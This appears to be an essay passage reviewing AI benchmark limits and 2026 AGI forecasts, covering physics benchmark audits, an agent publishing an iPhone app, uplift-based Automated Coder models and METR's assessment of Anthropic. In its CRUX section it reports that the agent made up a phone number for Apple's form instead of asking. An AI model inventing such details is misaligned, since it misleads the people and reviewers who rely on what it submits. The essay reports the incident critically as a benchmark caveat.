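An earlier test found a far larger weakness in vision. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported results on 17 kinds of task that require looking over a picture carefully, such as counting the loops in a tangle. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, with 10.6%, but scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Three people averaged 96.1%. Even as older tests became saturated, people could still write tests that were easy for them and very hard for the leading models of that summer. GPT-6 Astra came out later, and its results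 on ARC-AGI-3 are a reason not to assume the gap will last.

François Chollet proposed in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer write tests that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is harder to meet than saturating any existing list of tests, and progress toward it is harder to measure. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of inventing new ideas. If AI fails it at first, that will reveal something the first three tests missed. But because invention is hard for most people too, such a failure would be weaker evidence about whether AI matches people than failure on the coffee mugs.

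### Where tests underestimate AI

Test scores can also be too low. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts re-graded answers on six physics benchmarks. All six had flaws, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the apparent failures the experts audited. On a test like that, a model can reach the practical ceiling well below 100%, and readers would mistake the remaining gap for a lack of physics ability.

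Kapoor and colleagues list further reasons why benchmarks understate ability. An agent may fail a task because a website requires it to prove it is human, so the failure doesn't show whether it could have done the rest. Cost also limits what benchmarks can test, because they need many tasks and their designers can't afford to spend thousands of dollars on each one. It cost about $20,000 for Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic to have Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A benchmark with a hundred tasks of that size would cost about $2 million for every model tested.

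The researchers therefore want more open-world evaluations, which are long, messy tasks in real settings that people judge by closely reading what the AI did. In the first experiment of their CRUX project, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to make a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing the code was the easy part. The agent also had to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy on the web, fill in Apple's forms and get through a review by Apple's staff. The researchers let it ask them for help but warned that unnecessary requests would count against it.

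The agent built an app for breathing exercises and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers recorded two errors. The agent lost track of where its login details were, so a person had to step in, and it made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the right one. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had made a decision.

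This is better evidence about publishing apps than a high score on coding problems. But it is a single run with a very simple app, after two rehearsals and about eight hours of human work on the set-up. It shows that an agent could do the job, but gives no success rate. The purpose was to find out how much AI can do, but the invented phone number shows how a benchmark could overstate it. A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a complete success.

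The most dramatic example of an ability beyond what a benchmark can measure comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Leaked answers can't explain the result, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Even a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 could not have shown this ability.

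Alpöge did guide the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The achievement also fits what Kapoor and colleagues say about automatic checking, since Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid. The proof is weaker evidence of how well AI could do jobs such as running a school, where no program can confirm that a decision was right.

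### Whether AGI would be a turning point

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no capability threshold at which AI's effects on the world suddenly change. This claim would matter even if benchmarks measured general ability perfectly. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose arrival was unmistakable. If a company declared that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and governments would have no particular reason to act differently the next day.

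Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains why. Better AI methods have to become useful products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. The essay compares this with electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories and changed how they organized and trained their workers. The App Store experiment had a similar delay on a much smaller scale, with the agent working for 45 minutes and then waiting ten days for Apple.

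The comparison with electricity may make the change look slower than it will be. A company can deliver a better model to all its customers overnight, without new wiring. A capable enough AI could also help organizations redesign themselves, which electric motors never did. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that laws, liability and the need to earn trust would still slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. That seems right for hospitals, but much less so for an AI company that uses its own models to write code.

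In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, and they urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this must lead to superintelligence.

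They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. AI research involves both kinds, from speeding up training code to choosing what to study.

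## 2026: forecasters turn to measured speed-ups in AI research

By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had compared the numbers in their AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

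The grade depends partly on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the scenario's 85%. AI's speed-up of AI research was also behind, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the time they wrote the scenario. The later part of *AI 2027* depends more on that speed-up than on anything else they graded.

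A November 2025 note in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. (A year can be the most likely one even if the chance of AGI by the end of it is well under half.) News reports in January 2026 therefore misstated the forecast when they described the group as pushing back a prediction of AGI in 2027, though some of its dates had slipped. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By the start of 2026, he expected the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, in early 2032. An Automated Coder is AI that an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers, if it had to choose. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the group behind the scenario, then moved the medians earlier, Lifland's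 to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Most other forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026.

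Forecasters did much better on the economy than on benchmark scores. Todd finds that he and most others were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. People who underestimated the scores did not generally underestimate the economic effects, and anyone who had predicted an economic upheaval from the scores alone would have been wrong.

### From time horizons to uplift

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. Lifland and his co-authors then explained why they now preferred another measure. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he required from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. People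 also disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, and the assumed acceleration can change the forecast a great deal.

Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If U is the uplift today, A the uplift at which AI becomes an Automated Coder, and D the doubling time of the excess, then

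months remaining = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. The post mentions other possible values for each input, and substituting them one at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
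|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

None of these changes moves the date by more than about a year. That is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, for which Lifland's range for the required length was wide. A slower trend would move the date more, to early 2030 if the excess doubled only every ten months.

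The data on uplift are the weak point. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff in April 2026, and the value of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thinks that range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The growth rate rests mainly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures mean that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The threshold is a judgment informed by the group's larger model.

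Exaggeration in the surveys distorts the estimated level more than the growth rate. If staff always report twice the true excess, the estimated doubling time is still correct. But their bias may have grown along with their enthusiasm. METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and cited earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, asked Anthropic to disclose what question staff had answered in the April survey and how long they had spent on it.

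In August, the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 80% interval stretched to 2070. They did not take these dates straight from the simple model. Kokotajlo got similar dates from uplift, time horizons and company revenue. He found this encouraging, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

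### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can show what AI can do but not how much it speeds up AI development, and that better evidence of a speed-up has to come from inside the companies. From August to October 2026, METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

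METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

METR set out to measure a speed-up in research, but its main published measurement comes from benchmarks. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models. The index can keep rising as older tests saturate, because harder ones can extend the scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier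 scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Progress was already fast in the period METR used for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, around the time companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Progress can therefore speed up a great deal without AI doing the research, so the 80% figure needs its own evidence. Little of that evidence is public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

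### The forecast for 2027

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the assessment to bring their dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

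All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Their methods give the following dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

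| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
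| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The ECI method forecasts research ability from a composite of benchmarks. It assumes that each extra point on the index multiplies uplift by a factor that will keep growing steadily. The forecast date is December if the staff reports of past uplift are accurate, or July if all the speed-up happened within the past year.

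The agreement between the rows is weaker support than it looks because several rows use data from the same company. The full model had also failed to predict the speed-up it now has to match, and the forecasters could not settle on why. They call the METR report the biggest influence on their new dates.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If training computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the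 square root of labour, so labour must speed up by four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up today at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds such a figure hard to believe. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. (This fits a rule that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, since a team one forty-ninth as large, or about 2%, would be one-seventh as fast.) When OpenAI put a similar choice to its staff, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which by the same reasoning implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

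That comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total speed-up must be larger than 1.3. The comparison also comes from a different company. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is so wide that how the question was asked probably explains much of it.

Tadepalli suggests that faster growth in the computing used for experiments may also have contributed to the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training computing did not explain much of it, but did not rule out a contribution from experiments. If computing for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing, so higher productivity and more computing are likely to occur together. AI would then need to contribute less than Cotra's arithmetic implies.

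### Figures from OpenAI and Google

Naam found a different reason for doubt. At 80% success, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. He also estimated the leading horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer because they compare the same models.

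The company data behind this comparison come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, and Google's documents on Gemini 4 Argon. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of OpenAI's results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

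These results support Naam's claim that real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks, but the size of the gap depends on the success rate used to measure it. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two and a half hours, which is about twelve times the 80% horizon, compared with only about five times on METR's tasks. Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% success would therefore shrink to roughly 13-fold at 50%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the gap was only two or three times for tasks picked at random inside AI companies, and that it was not growing quickly.

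One of the three objections Naam responds to is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, AI would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On a curve like METR's, this would cut the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to about two-thirds. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, including why it is so wide at 80%. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain why Naam finds the gap growing, but harder assignments might. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work.

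Another objection is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Naam infers the benchmark horizons from ECI, so any error in the conversion carries over into his ratios. The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case its competitors' data would be of little use in judging METR's finding. Naam wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which would be the most direct way to find out. Tadepalli points to Google's newest models, which have caught up on public tests even though the company reports no great speed-up from AI.

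In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. However, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI may have become more useful in the weeks between, or it may matter to particular models without speeding up the whole process. The interview gave no measurement comparable to the October assessment, so it is weak evidence that the assessment is outdated.

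### Disagreements about dates and about milestones

Other forecasters still expect human-level AI decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute published these forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026.

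Someone could accept these dates and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, since AI research is only one occupation. The Automated Coder is an even narrower milestone. Much of the apparent gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from people forecasting different things.

The AI Futures Project's broader milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is much closer to the panel's. It requires more skill than the panel's 90th-percentile standard, though the panel's milestone covers every occupation without exception. The project's 35% to 65% chance before 2028 conflicts with the panel's median of 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. These differences probably can't explain a gap of two decades.

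Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what happens after AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project expects such AI to improve quickly at everything else. As Tadepalli notes, people who expect AGI much later often dispute this, because AI may need data from other fields that it cannot collect quickly. Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, METR's assessment doesn't address whether progress in AI research would spread quickly to other fields.
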